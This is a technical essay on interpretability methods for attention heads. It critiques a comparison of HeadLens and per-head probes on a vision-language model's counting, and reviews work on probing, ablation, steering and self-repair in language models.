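Only one published experiment appears to apply both methods to the same heads. Che and colleagues ran HeadLens and their version of Attention Lens on Qwen2.5-VL-7B while it counted coloured shapes, and concluded that HeadLens is better for finding circuits. HeadLens singled out fewer heads, but the two set-ups differ in several ways, and the paper's patching results show that HeadLens cannot decode some of the heads that matter most.

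### The images and the lenses

The images come from SynPoly, a set that Che and colleagues generated. Each is a white square, 336 pixels on a side, with one to ten small polygons at random positions. The polygons have three to six sides and random colours. The comparison used 2,000 images, 200 for each count. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts the polygons correctly 54% of the time, compared with 76% for black dots.

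The researchers trained HeadLens's 28 translators and the 784 per-head probes on these images. They report training each translator for 500 steps and each probe for 300.

On one graphics card, HeadLens took 37.9 seconds and the probes took 2,385 seconds, or 63 times as long. The probes needed 17 times as many steps, and each step took nearly four times as long as a translator's, even though a probe has 1/28 as many parameters. Che and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of setting up the optimiser, loading the data and running separate passes for every probe. More efficient code could presumably remove much of that overhead. Even at 40 minutes per run, a researcher could run the probes several times with different controls.

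### Few heads or many

The main measure is top-1 agreement, the share of images on which a head's highest-ranked token matches the model's, whether or not the model's count is correct.

| Measure | HeadLens | Per-head probes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean top-1 agreement | 0.157 | 0.405 |
| KL divergence from the model's output | Spread from 0 to 30 | Below 3 for nearly all heads |
| Best score ÷ mean score | 0.772 ÷ 0.134 = 5.8 | 0.639 ÷ 0.229 = 2.8 |
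| Run time | 37.9 s | 2,385.1 s |

Agreement was high across most of layers 14 to 27 with the probes, but only a few heads in layer 26 stood out with HeadLens. Both methods identified heads 24, 25 and 26 in that layer, which Che and colleagues take as confirmation that these heads are the core of the counting circuit.

The best-to-mean ratio is harder to interpret. Che and colleagues compute it from the visual grounding score, defined as the share of colour and shape words among a head's top ten tokens, and they have a different name for the share of number words. If that label is right, the ratio of 5.8 shows that HeadLens concentrates colour and shape words in a few heads, and the paper places most such heads in layer 1, far from the counting heads. But the label may be a mistake, since the best score of 0.772 is very close to the 77% counting accuracy that another table gives for L26H25.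 Either way, a high ratio shows only that a few heads score far above the rest, and these may not be the counting heads.

Che and colleagues did their patching on dot images, where 43 of the 784 heads passed the importance threshold of 0.05. The map of important heads is therefore based on different images than those used for the two lens maps.

### The case for HeadLens

Che and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

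1. Few heads affect the count.
2. Some of those that do perform intermediate steps, such as moving visual information to a text position, so their outputs need not resemble the answer.
3. Attention Lens still trains a probe on every head to reproduce the answer, and nothing ties the probe to the output matrix.
4. The probes therefore make nearly every head look important, which buries the few that are.
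5. HeadLens trains on the heads' sum and decodes each head through its own slice, so only heads that contribute give a strong signal.
6. Finding a circuit means separating those heads from the rest, so HeadLens is the better method.

The patching result supports the claim that few heads matter on their own, though the number of important heads is slightly puzzling. The last of the 20 most important heads listed in the paper scores 0.054. If 43 heads exceed 0.05, the other 23 must all score between 0.05 and 0.054, unless the count includes heads with negative scores, whose replacement moved the answer the other way. The second explanation seems likelier because the paper's plot of head importance shows only positive scores.

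The point about intermediate steps holds for both methods. HeadLens also trains its translators to reproduce the model's final answer, and the comparison scores both methods by how often they reproduce it. A head that locates the dots without counting them should therefore score badly under HeadLens, even if the model depends on it heavily.

Separate training probably explains the difference between the maps better than the output matrix does. Che and colleagues suggest that HeadLens gives weak signals for information in "subspaces projected away by" the output matrix, but a slice of that matrix projects nothing away if it has full rank.

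### What the probes' scores could mean

The probes' low KL divergences are much less informative than they look. Each probe was trained to minimise KL divergence on its own head, whereas no translator was trained on a single head. A probe can also reach a low divergence while ignoring its input. Suppose each of the ten numbers is the model's answer on a tenth of the images, and the model always assigns 90% probability to its answer and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other nine numbers. A probe that outputs the best constant distribution then has a divergence of 1.76, and nearly all the heads had divergences anywhere below 3.

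The mean agreement of 0.405 also needs a baseline: the share of images on which the model gives its most common answer. The paper doesn't report this share, but its accuracy figures limit how large it can be. For example, the model can correctly answer "five" on at most 10% of the images, and "five" can be off by one on at most another 20%. The model is off by more than one on only 18% of the images, so it can answer "five" on at most 48% of them. It is unlikely to give one answer that often, but the published figures don't rule it out.

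The pattern across layers is better evidence that the probes detected information about the count. If they had all learned to predict a constant, they would have scored about the same in every layer. Layers 0 to 13 contain half the heads, so if the probes there averaged 0.2, those in layers 14 to 27 must have averaged 0.61. In a separate experiment, Che and colleagues averaged the residual-stream vectors at the positions of the objects and trained a small nonlinear classifier to predict the count. Its accuracy rose sharply between layers 15 and 23, which fits the probe results. Information about the count is probably available to many heads in the later layers, even if only a few of them affect the answer.

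Che and colleagues do not report a constant baseline, a run with shuffled targets or a test on held-out images. The 2,000 images match SynPoly's test set in size and balance. In describing the comparison, they do not mention splitting these images into one group for training the lenses and another for scoring them.

Testing on held-out images matters more for HeadLens than for the probes. A probe has only 128 inputs, far too few to memorise 2,000 images, but a HeadLens translator has 3,584. If training used one position per image, a translator could in principle fit meaningless targets for all 2,000 images. Five hundred training steps may be too few for that, but only testing on new images or training on shuffled targets would show how much of a translator's fit is memorisation.

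### How sparse the HeadLens map is

A decoder that produced nonsense for all but one head would give an extremely sparse map. The wide spread of KL divergences under HeadLens is ambiguous for the same reason. If a head's decoded distribution puts nearly all its weight on one token, a divergence of 30 means the model gives that token a probability of about $e^{-30}$, or one in ten trillion. The head may have nothing to do with counting, or the translator may work badly on a vector unlike the sums it was trained on.

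The mean agreement suggests that the map isn't as sparse as it looks. If all 43 important heads matched the model's answer on every image, they would add only $43/784 = 0.055$ to the mean. To reach 0.157, the other 741 heads would still have to average

$$\frac{0.157 \times 784 - 43}{741} \approx 0.108.$$

So even on this generous assumption, the heads outside the circuit decode to the model's answer on more than a tenth of the images. A head that always decoded to the same number could match the answer as often. This rate would make sense if the translators' constants favoured number tokens, because a weak head's reading comes mostly from the constant.

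This is hard to reconcile with the results on dot images, where Che and colleagues report no sign of numbers in Qwen's layers until layer 22. If layers 0 to 19 had scored zero on the polygons too, the remaining eight layers would have averaged 0.55, which is hardly sparse. The translators trained on polygons may behave differently from those trained on dots. Decoding a vector of zeros with both sets would help show whether their constants explain the discrepancy.

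### Important heads that HeadLens cannot read

The list of the 20 most important heads allows a more direct check, since it gives each head's importance next to its HeadLens reading. The two right-hand columns below show how often the true count was among the head's top ten tokens and how often it ranked first. (Che and colleagues attribute the importance scores to patching in the text and to ablation in the table's caption.)

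| Rank | Head | Importance | Attention on image | Count in top ten | Count ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L26H26 | 0.801 | 3% | 83% | 55% |
| 2 | L26H24 | 0.792 | 30% | 83% | 53% |
| 3 | L26H25 | 0.716 | 31% | 92% | 77% |
| 4 | L18H10 | 0.521 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| 5 | L16H1 | 0.393 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 6 | L22H13 | 0.289 | 54% | 68% | 48% |
| 8 | L16H0 | 0.222 | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| 9 | L22H8 | 0.198 | 71% | 7% | 0% |
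| 12 | L19H23 | 0.154 | 54% | 30% | 14% |

L18H10 and L16H1 are the fourth and fifth most important heads in the model, but HeadLens almost never ranks the right number first for either. A researcher who used only HeadLens to find counting heads would discard both and keep L19H23, which has less than a third of L18H10's importance.

These aren't the only exceptions. Always decoding to the same number would give 10% accuracy on evenly balanced images, and 11 of the 20 heads do no better. The rank correlation between importance and accuracy across the 20 heads is 0.47, where 1 means the two orderings match and about 0 means they are unrelated. Without the three heads in layer 26, it drops to 0.14. HeadLens results match patching results for those three heads, but HeadLens accuracy is a poor guide to the relative importance of the other 17.

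Some of the low-scoring heads also seem to give the same reading for every image. For L16H1, L16H0 and two other heads, the right count is among the top ten tokens on 10% of images and never ranks first. A head would get the same scores if its top ten always included the same single number, below first place. Publishing the tokens for each count would show whether the top ten change with the image.

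Che and colleagues also use the readings to classify heads. They call a head an aggregation head if its top token gives the right count more than 10% of the time, which is the score of a constant answer, and it pays relatively little attention to the image. The other main group is the routing heads, which take information from the image. The main text requires a routing head's top tokens to include many number words, whereas the appendix describes routing heads as attending mostly to the image and says they "do not directly encode numerical information". L18H10 and L16H1 fit only the appendix's description. The accuracy given for L23H19 also differs, without explanation, between the main text (32.9%) and the table (17%).

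A list of important heads can show which of them HeadLens misses, but not which unimportant heads it wrongly picks out. L26H8 may be one of these, since it decodes to "1" whenever an object is present but is not in the top 20. Checking for such errors requires both scores for all 784 heads. A simple measure could count how many of each lens's 43 highest-scoring heads are among the 43 that patching selected. Two random sets of that size would share 2.4 heads on average.

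Che and colleagues also used their circuit to improve the model. They fine-tuned it on counting, then sharpened the attention of the routing and aggregation heads and rescaled their outputs. The head adjustments raised its accuracy at counting objects in generated photographs from 82.3% to 84.8%, and its average on three general benchmarks from 59.45 to 59.59. Che and colleagues based the strength of each adjustment on the importance scores, not on HeadLens, and they report no comparison with randomly chosen heads. The gains are therefore little evidence that the decoded tokens are right.

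### Heads that share values

The three counting heads in layer 26 (heads 24, 25 and 26) share one value projection, so they are not three independent findings. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seven heads share each set of keys and values, an arrangement that *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also lists. The model's code assigns each set to consecutive heads, which puts heads 21 to 27 in the same group.

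Each of the three activations is thus a weighted average of the same value vectors, though the weights differ. L26H26 puts 3% of its attention on the image, compared with about 30% for the other two. But if the value vector at some text position encodes the answer, every head in the group that attends there gives its probe the same information, so all three probes could succeed because of one shared set of values.

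Heads in a group share the same internal coordinates, so one can test whether a probe trained on L26H24 also works, unchanged, on L26H25 and L26H26. If it does, the three heads carry the answer in the same form. One could then try the probe on heads 21, 22, 23 and 27, which receive the same values but are not among the 20 most important heads. High accuracy there would show that a probe can find the answer in heads that contribute little to it.

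In layer 22, heads 7, 8 and 13 share values and are all in the top 20, but HeadLens ranks the right count first on 48% of images for head 13 and on none for the other two. Different attention patterns or different output slices could explain this. If probes could decode the count equally well from all three heads' activations, the more likely cause would be the slices or the way the translator treats what the heads write.

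The whole list is clustered in the same way. Its 20 heads come from only 11 of the model's 112 groups, while 20 heads chosen at random would come from about 19. Since heads in a group can carry overlapping information, patching them one at a time could miss heads that substitute for one another. Patching whole groups would help check for such heads.

### The missing run

HeadLens and the probes differ in which vector they decode, whether heads share a map, and whether training uses one head or the sum of heads. Two more runs would separate the effects of these differences.

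| Run | Vector decoded | Maps | Training input |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeadLens | Head write | One per layer | Sum of 28 writes |
| Attention Lens, as tested | Head activation | One per head | One head's activation |
| Missing run | Head write | One per head | One head's write |
| Pooled run | Head write | One per layer | Single writes from all 28 heads |

The missing run changes only the probe's position. It takes the head write, which has already passed through the output matrix, and trains a separate map for each head:

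$$q_h = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(p_h V_h + c_h)\, W_U\big).$$

Full-sized matrices $V_h$ would require about 10 billion parameters for 784 heads, most of them wasted because each head writes to at most 128 dimensions. The translators in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, which add a learned low-rank correction to the identity, would need about 0.9 million parameters per head at rank 128 and could still represent every affine map of what the head writes.

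If mean agreement stayed near 0.405, skipping the output matrix could not have made the original map so dense. The likely cause would be training each head separately. Agreement is expected to stay near that value because probes on the activation and on the write can compute the same functions.

If agreement fell towards 0.157 instead, the output matrix would matter in practice. Its slices might shrink the directions that encode the answer so much that 300 training steps are too few to find them. Longer training should then narrow the gap, and the heads that took longest to recover would be those that write the information most weakly. If agreement fell only partway, the same comparison would be needed for each head.

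The pooled run keeps HeadLens's shared translator but trains it on single writes instead of their sum. If the resulting map were as dense as the probes', training on the sum would explain why HeadLens's map is sparse. If the map were still sparse, the shared translator would explain the sparsity, at least for training runs of this length.

Sakarvadia and colleagues came close to the missing run in 2023. Their original lenses almost certainly decode head writes, but they used GPT-2 Small and ordinary text. They also had a different purpose. In a table comparing Attention Lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, they mark it as identifying concepts relevant to the input but not as giving early predictions of the model's output. Their training loss rewards such predictions, so it is reasonable to score the lens on them, but a head could fail that test and still yield useful concepts.

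### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of the comparison or a direct reply to it. Four of the researchers behind Attention Lens have since worked on *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, which describes lenses as observational decoders that cannot establish causal mechanisms by themselves. Its lenses cover the residual stream, attention blocks and MLPs, and the components where a behaviour was most visible were not always those where intervening worked best. This is a reason to doubt Che and colleagues' claim that HeadLens measures a head's "causal contribution", because HeadLens computes exactly what a head writes but does not test what happens when that is changed.

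*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a stronger causal test on Qwen3-VL, a newer model in the same family. The study examined heads that attend to the object the model is about to name. It patched in these heads' outputs from a run with a different image and a question in another language. The model then named the other image's shape in 82.0% of cases, still in the language of its own question. Patching the same number of random heads never made it name the other shape. A separate set of 16 heads supplied the language. Patching them changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never copied the shape.

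The object-naming heads' top tokens were always English or Chinese, whatever the language of the question. If counting heads behave similarly, top-1 agreement could miss some of them. For example, HeadLens decoded L26H26 to the Chinese character for "three" on a dot image. If the model had answered with the digit "3", a token-by-token comparison would have counted the two as a mismatch.

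## Information that is present, written or used

The counting model depends on heads L18H10 and L16H1, but HeadLens cannot read them. In the two-head example, a probe can read the count from head B, even though no answer depends on that head. The phrase "represents the count" can stand for any of four claims, so whether it applies to any of these heads depends on which claim is meant.

| Claim | Meaning | Usual test |
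|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can predict the label from the activation $z_h$ | Probe accuracy on new examples, with controls |
| Written | The head write $p_h$ differs between labels | Comparing $z_h W_O^h$ across inputs |
| Direct effect | The write changes the answer's logits when everything else stays fixed | Direct logit attribution |
| Used | The output changes when the write changes and later layers are free to respond | Patching or ablation |

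The size of the change in the last row is called the total effect.

### Which claims imply which

If a head writes different vectors for three dots and seven dots, its activations must differ too, because the write is the activation multiplied by a fixed matrix, the head's slice of the output projection. Different activations are guaranteed to produce different writes only if that slice has full rank. If both rows of a slice were $(1,0,0,0)$, the activations $(2,1)$ for three dots and $(1,2)$ for seven would both produce the write $(3,0,0,0)$, so the count could be decoded from the activations but not from the write. Such slices should be rare in trained models, so information that can be decoded from a head's activations is nearly always written too, though the difference it makes to the write may be small.

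What a head writes can vary with the label without having a direct effect. Head B's write has none because it varies only in the fourth coordinate, which the unembedding does not use. A head can also have a direct effect without carrying any information. For example, a head that added $(1,0,0,0)$ on every image would raise the logit for "three" by 1, like a bias.

Head B starts to matter if a later layer uses its coordinate. Add an MLP with a single neuron that computes

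$$n = \max(0,\; x_4 - 3)$$

and adds $2n$ to the logit for "three". On the three-dot image, the residual stream after attention is $(2,1,3,4)$, so $n = 1$ and the logits for "three" and "seven" are 4 and 1. Without head B the stream is $(2,1,0,3)$, so $n = 0$ and the logits are 2 and 1. Head B now accounts for two thirds of the model's margin. Its activation, its write and its direct effect are exactly what they were before the MLP existed. No formula that takes only the write and the unembedding can therefore tell whether the model uses a head.

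If patching a head's output from a three-dot image into a seven-dot image changes the model's answer, the head must have written different vectors for the two images. The vectors may differ because of the amount of black in the images rather than the number of dots. Zero ablation can't show that the head's output differs between images, because deleting a constant that later layers rely on can also damage the model.

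### Removing what a probe finds

To go from "decodable" to "used", one can delete the information that a probe relies on and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They fitted a linear classifier to BERT's vectors for some property, such as part of speech, and projected out the directions that it used. For a single direction $w$, this step is

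$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

They then fitted another classifier to what was left and repeated this until the classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
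|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property is about −0.09. Six points are too few to establish much, but they show that higher probe accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a property is more important to the model. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence either way, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions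 ruins the model whichever ones they are.

The phrase-boundary result is limited because BERT could see the word it had to output. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT therefore seems to make some use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that the model may use this information at an earlier stage, before the vectors they edited. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance doesn't prove the information is unused, because the model may have a second copy of it or another way to reach the same answer.

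The procedure would suit a per-head probe. One could project the count out of L26H24's activation, run the rest of the model, and compare the damage with that from removing random directions. With ten counts, each round would remove ten of the activation's 128 dimensions, so the random control would matter after only a few rounds.

### Brackets

In ordinary text, nobody knows exactly which variables a model should track. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. A model could solve the task by attending to that opening bracket. It could also track the depth, the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2,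 1, 0 in the example.

The depth was decodable. In four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types of bracket, linear probes on the residual stream explained 71–89% of its variance. Yet removing the probe's direction had no effect on accuracy. Sharma and colleagues also tested the distance between brackets in the tree of nested pairs. Removing eight of the 64 dimensions along the distance probe's directions cost 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random dimensions cost 48.5. (Distance is a weaker example, because in the basic model the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true values.)

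Accuracy did, however, depend on the attention pattern. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head put about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that one connection lowered accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for a random connection. The same contrast appeared when the architecture was trained on simple English sentences whose verb had to agree with the subject. Blocking the connection from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the first layer had taken over part of the task.

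An appendix result complicates the conclusion that the model doesn't use the probes' directions. When Sharma and colleagues removed those directions from the head's queries and keys, the share of attention on the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They mention no random baseline for this test, and removing any 8 to 32 of the 64 dimensions would do some harm. Still, the probes' location can reconcile the two results. The probes took their input from the output of the last block, which only the unembedding receives. If the researchers also removed the directions there, the lack of an effect shows that the unembedding doesn't use them, just as it doesn't use head B's fourth coordinate. The attention head could still have used them earlier. A finding that directions are "not used" therefore applies to only one place in the model, and a probe result for a head needs the same qualification.

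### Steering heads that a probe selected

Another way to test a probe is to push the activation along the direction it found. The best-known example on single heads is inference-time intervention (ITI). In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B, an open Meta model with 1,024 heads, answer more truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers.

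They proceeded as follows:

1. They joined each question to one of its answers and recorded every head's activation at the last token, before the output matrix.
2. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones.
3. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy on held-out pairs and kept the best 48.
4. For each of these heads, they took the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones, which gives a direction $\theta_h$.
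5. While the model generated an answer, they added a multiple of that direction to the head's activation at every token.

With $\sigma_h$ for the spread of the activations along the direction and $\alpha$ for the strength, the last step is

$$z_h \;\to\; z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_h \;\to\; p_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h W_O^h.$$

The best probe, on head 18 in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate. Li and colleagues give 50% as the baseline, but the data contain an average of 4.1 false answers for every 3.2 true ones, so always guessing "false" would score about 56%. A single probe on all the heads together reached 84.4%, only 1.1 points more than the best head alone. Either the other heads mostly contain the same information as that head, or a linear probe can't use what they add.

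The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always declining to comment. ITI raised this score for two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna. On multiple-choice questions, Alpaca improved much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%.

The comparisons on the original LLaMA-7B are more informative about the probes:

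| What the researchers added, and where | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5% |
| Random direction, selected heads | 31.2% |
| Probe's own weights, selected heads | 34.8% |
| Difference of averages, selected heads | 42.3% |
| Difference of averages, all heads | 35.4% |

The direction the probe used to separate true from false answers worked poorly for steering. Steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers produced nearly three times the gain over no steering. Even within one head, then, the direction that best separates two sets of activations can differ from the one that most changes the model's behaviour.

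Steering the selected heads also worked better than steering all of them, but this doesn't show that truthfulness is located in those heads, because ITI adds a vector that doesn't depend on the input. Li and colleagues point out that the additions for all the heads in a layer can be summed and stored in the layer's output bias, without adding computation at run time. Later layers receive the same input either way. The success of ITI therefore shows that certain constant vectors make the model more truthful, but not whether the selected heads normally write those vectors, or whether the model depends on them when they do. Li and colleagues explicitly don't claim to give a mechanistic account.

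### Were the selected heads special?

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment on Alpaca, steering 16 heads, and added a comparison with randomly chosen heads. Steering the 16 heads with the most accurate probes worked much better than steering any of 16 random sets of the same size ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. These results at first seemed to support using probes to choose heads.

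They suspected that this comparison was unfair. ITI uses the same activations both to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors, so a head with an inaccurate probe also gets a noisy vector. To be fair to the random heads, one should find the best possible edit for each set. Wang and Veitch did so by training the edit to raise the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones. Let $o = [z_1, \dots, z_H]$ be the layer's activations placed end to end. The edit adds

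$$(o \cdot a)\sum_{h \in \text{chosen}} b_h W_O^h$$

to the attention output, where training sets the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. The sum determines the direction of the edit, and $o \cdot a$ determines its strength on each input.

Trained edits to the 16 probe-selected heads worked about as well as a similar edit spread over every head in the model, which Wang and Veitch treat as the best achievable result. But trained edits to random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well, including the sets that had failed under ITI. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 heads one at a time. For five of them, editing the single head worked as well as the model-wide edit, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

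Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit at some location is little or no evidence that the behaviour is located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had made the related argument that successfully editing a fact doesn't show that the chosen component was necessary, or the best place to edit.

Defenders of the probes can reasonably reply that the formula above restricts only the direction of the edit to the chosen heads. The vector $a$ spans every head in the layer, so the strength of an edit at one random head can depend on information about truthfulness from the other 31 heads. This makes it less surprising that such an edit succeeds almost anywhere. Wang and Veitch chose the adaptive strength to get closer to the best possible edit, and note that a constant strength would also be possible. Restricting $a$ to the chosen heads would be a fairer test of what those heads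 contain.

Wang and Veitch also found a small remaining advantage for the probe-selected heads on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it generates, but warn that the evidence isn't rigorous. But both studies put new vectors into the heads. Testing whether the model normally depends on what the heads write about truthfulness would require removing it and checking whether the answers get worse.

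### Writes that later heads erase

A direct effect might seem safer than a probe, because it is part of the exact sum that makes up the logit. But other terms of the sum can depend on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate this with a toy model in which a component's output is $x$, normally equal to $u$, and a later component adds a response $f$:

$$y = x + f.$$

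Suppose one component writes $x = u$, a later component writes $f$, and the output is $y = x + f$. If the later component erases $x$, then $f = -x$, and $y$ is zero whether or not $x$ is deleted. If it instead repairs the loss of $x$, then $f = 0$ while $x is intact and $f = u$ once $x$ is deleted, so $y = u$ in both cases. In both models, direct logit attribution assigns $u$ to the first component, and ablating that component has no effect on $y$.

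Real models have something close to the erasing version. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with eight heads per layer. They measured how much of a head's write $p$ remains in the residual stream $x$ with the projection ratio

$$\frac{x \cdot p}{\|p\|^2},$$

which is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if nothing is left along its direction. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads added their outputs, and then fell to 0.12. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they typically cancelled 90.7% of its write.

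To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input to the heads' value matrices and changed nothing else. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. So the later heads take in L0H2's output and add roughly its negative, presumably after the layers in between have had a chance to use it.

Over 30 text samples, the contributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads to the margin between the model's top two tokens had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads offset about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. Someone who applied direct logit attribution only to L0H2 would therefore overestimate its influence on the answer.

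The researchers also built four prompts on which direct logit attribution is misleading. One is about something in a cupboard and ends "either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The method attributes a significant share of the model's preference for "bottom" over "top" to the head L0H2. When the researchers replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its attribution hardly changed, so it was pushing towards "bottom" regardless of the prompt. The attributions of four other leading heads changed a great deal.

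These prompts expose a slightly different problem from erasure, which is that a head can write much the same thing every time. Subtracting the head's average contribution over many prompts would reveal this, and Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers. They examined one head in one small model, so their results show that strong erasure can happen but not how common it is.

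### Components that compensate for a missing head

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this ablation did less damage than the layer's direct effect alone would account for. They had expected it to do at least as much, because it also deprives later layers of their input.

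This happened because other layers changed their outputs. In one example, when the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. They called this the Hydra effect. MLPs in later layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly contributed 1.0 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effects of the last few layers were almost entirely direct.

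This model has backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages them by randomly disabling parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would also encourage robustness, but they did not test this.

A whole layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour with single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

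$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

In Pythia-1B, they ablated each head by replacing its output over a million tokens of the model's training text. Self-repair followed the ablation of many heads in the later layers, and it also occurred in other families and sizes of model. It was rarely complete, so ablation still gave some signal. It was also very noisy. For the same head, later components might compensate fully on one token and hardly at all on the next, and on some tokens the model's prediction improved after the ablation. For certain heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect didn't predict the result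 of ablation at all.

Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation, which amplifies the remaining contributions when the loss of a head shrinks the residual stream. If the head is in the last layer and nothing else comes after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the ablation. A small change of scale goes a long way because it multiplies the whole logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the scale falls by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The change is then $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, and normalisation alone has repaired more than half the loss.

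One study estimates that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. It also examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. The normalisation scale fell on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output from other text, on 99% when it was replaced with its average, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero. The amount of apparent self-repair therefore depends partly on the type of ablation.

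Kadem and Zheng note that, even without such a response, ablating a single head can understate its importance if another head does the same job.

### What "causal contribution" can mean

Che and colleagues claim that HeadLens, by decoding through the output matrix, measures a head's causal contribution. How much of this is right becomes clear if one writes out what happens to a token's logit when the head is deleted. Let $x'$ be the final residual stream after the deletion, $s'$ its scale, and $\Delta c$ the change in a later component's output. Then

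$$\Delta\text{logit}_v = -\frac{p_h \cdot u_v}{s} \;+\; \sum_{c}\frac{\Delta c \cdot u_v}{s} \;+\; \left(\frac{1}{s'} - \frac{1}{s}\right) x' \cdot u_v.$$

The sum runs over all later heads and MLPs. The left-hand side is the total effect, and the first term on the right is the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole layers, that applying the unembedding with the scale frozen gives the direct effect of deleting a component and that ablation gives the total effect.

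The claim is exactly true of the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. It is also true of the direct effect on the logits if one uses the plain unembedding and freezes the scale. HeadLens meets neither condition, because it uses a learned translator and a separate normalisation. The claim is false of the total effect, because the head's write doesn't determine the other two terms. Adding one neuron changed head B's total effect on the margin from 0 to 2 without changing its write.

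Someone who prefers decoding through the output matrix can argue that the total effect is not obviously the better measure. The compensation that McGrath and colleagues observed happens only after part of the model is ablated. In the intact model, the head wrote the vector, and the vector was part of the logit. If later components restore 70% of what ablation removes, ablation understates what the head was doing on the actual input. McGrath and colleagues themselves ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that has the effect or with the components that would replace it. HeadLens may also capture some of the average influence of later layers, because its translator was trained to match the model's final output, but it learns this influence only from correlations.

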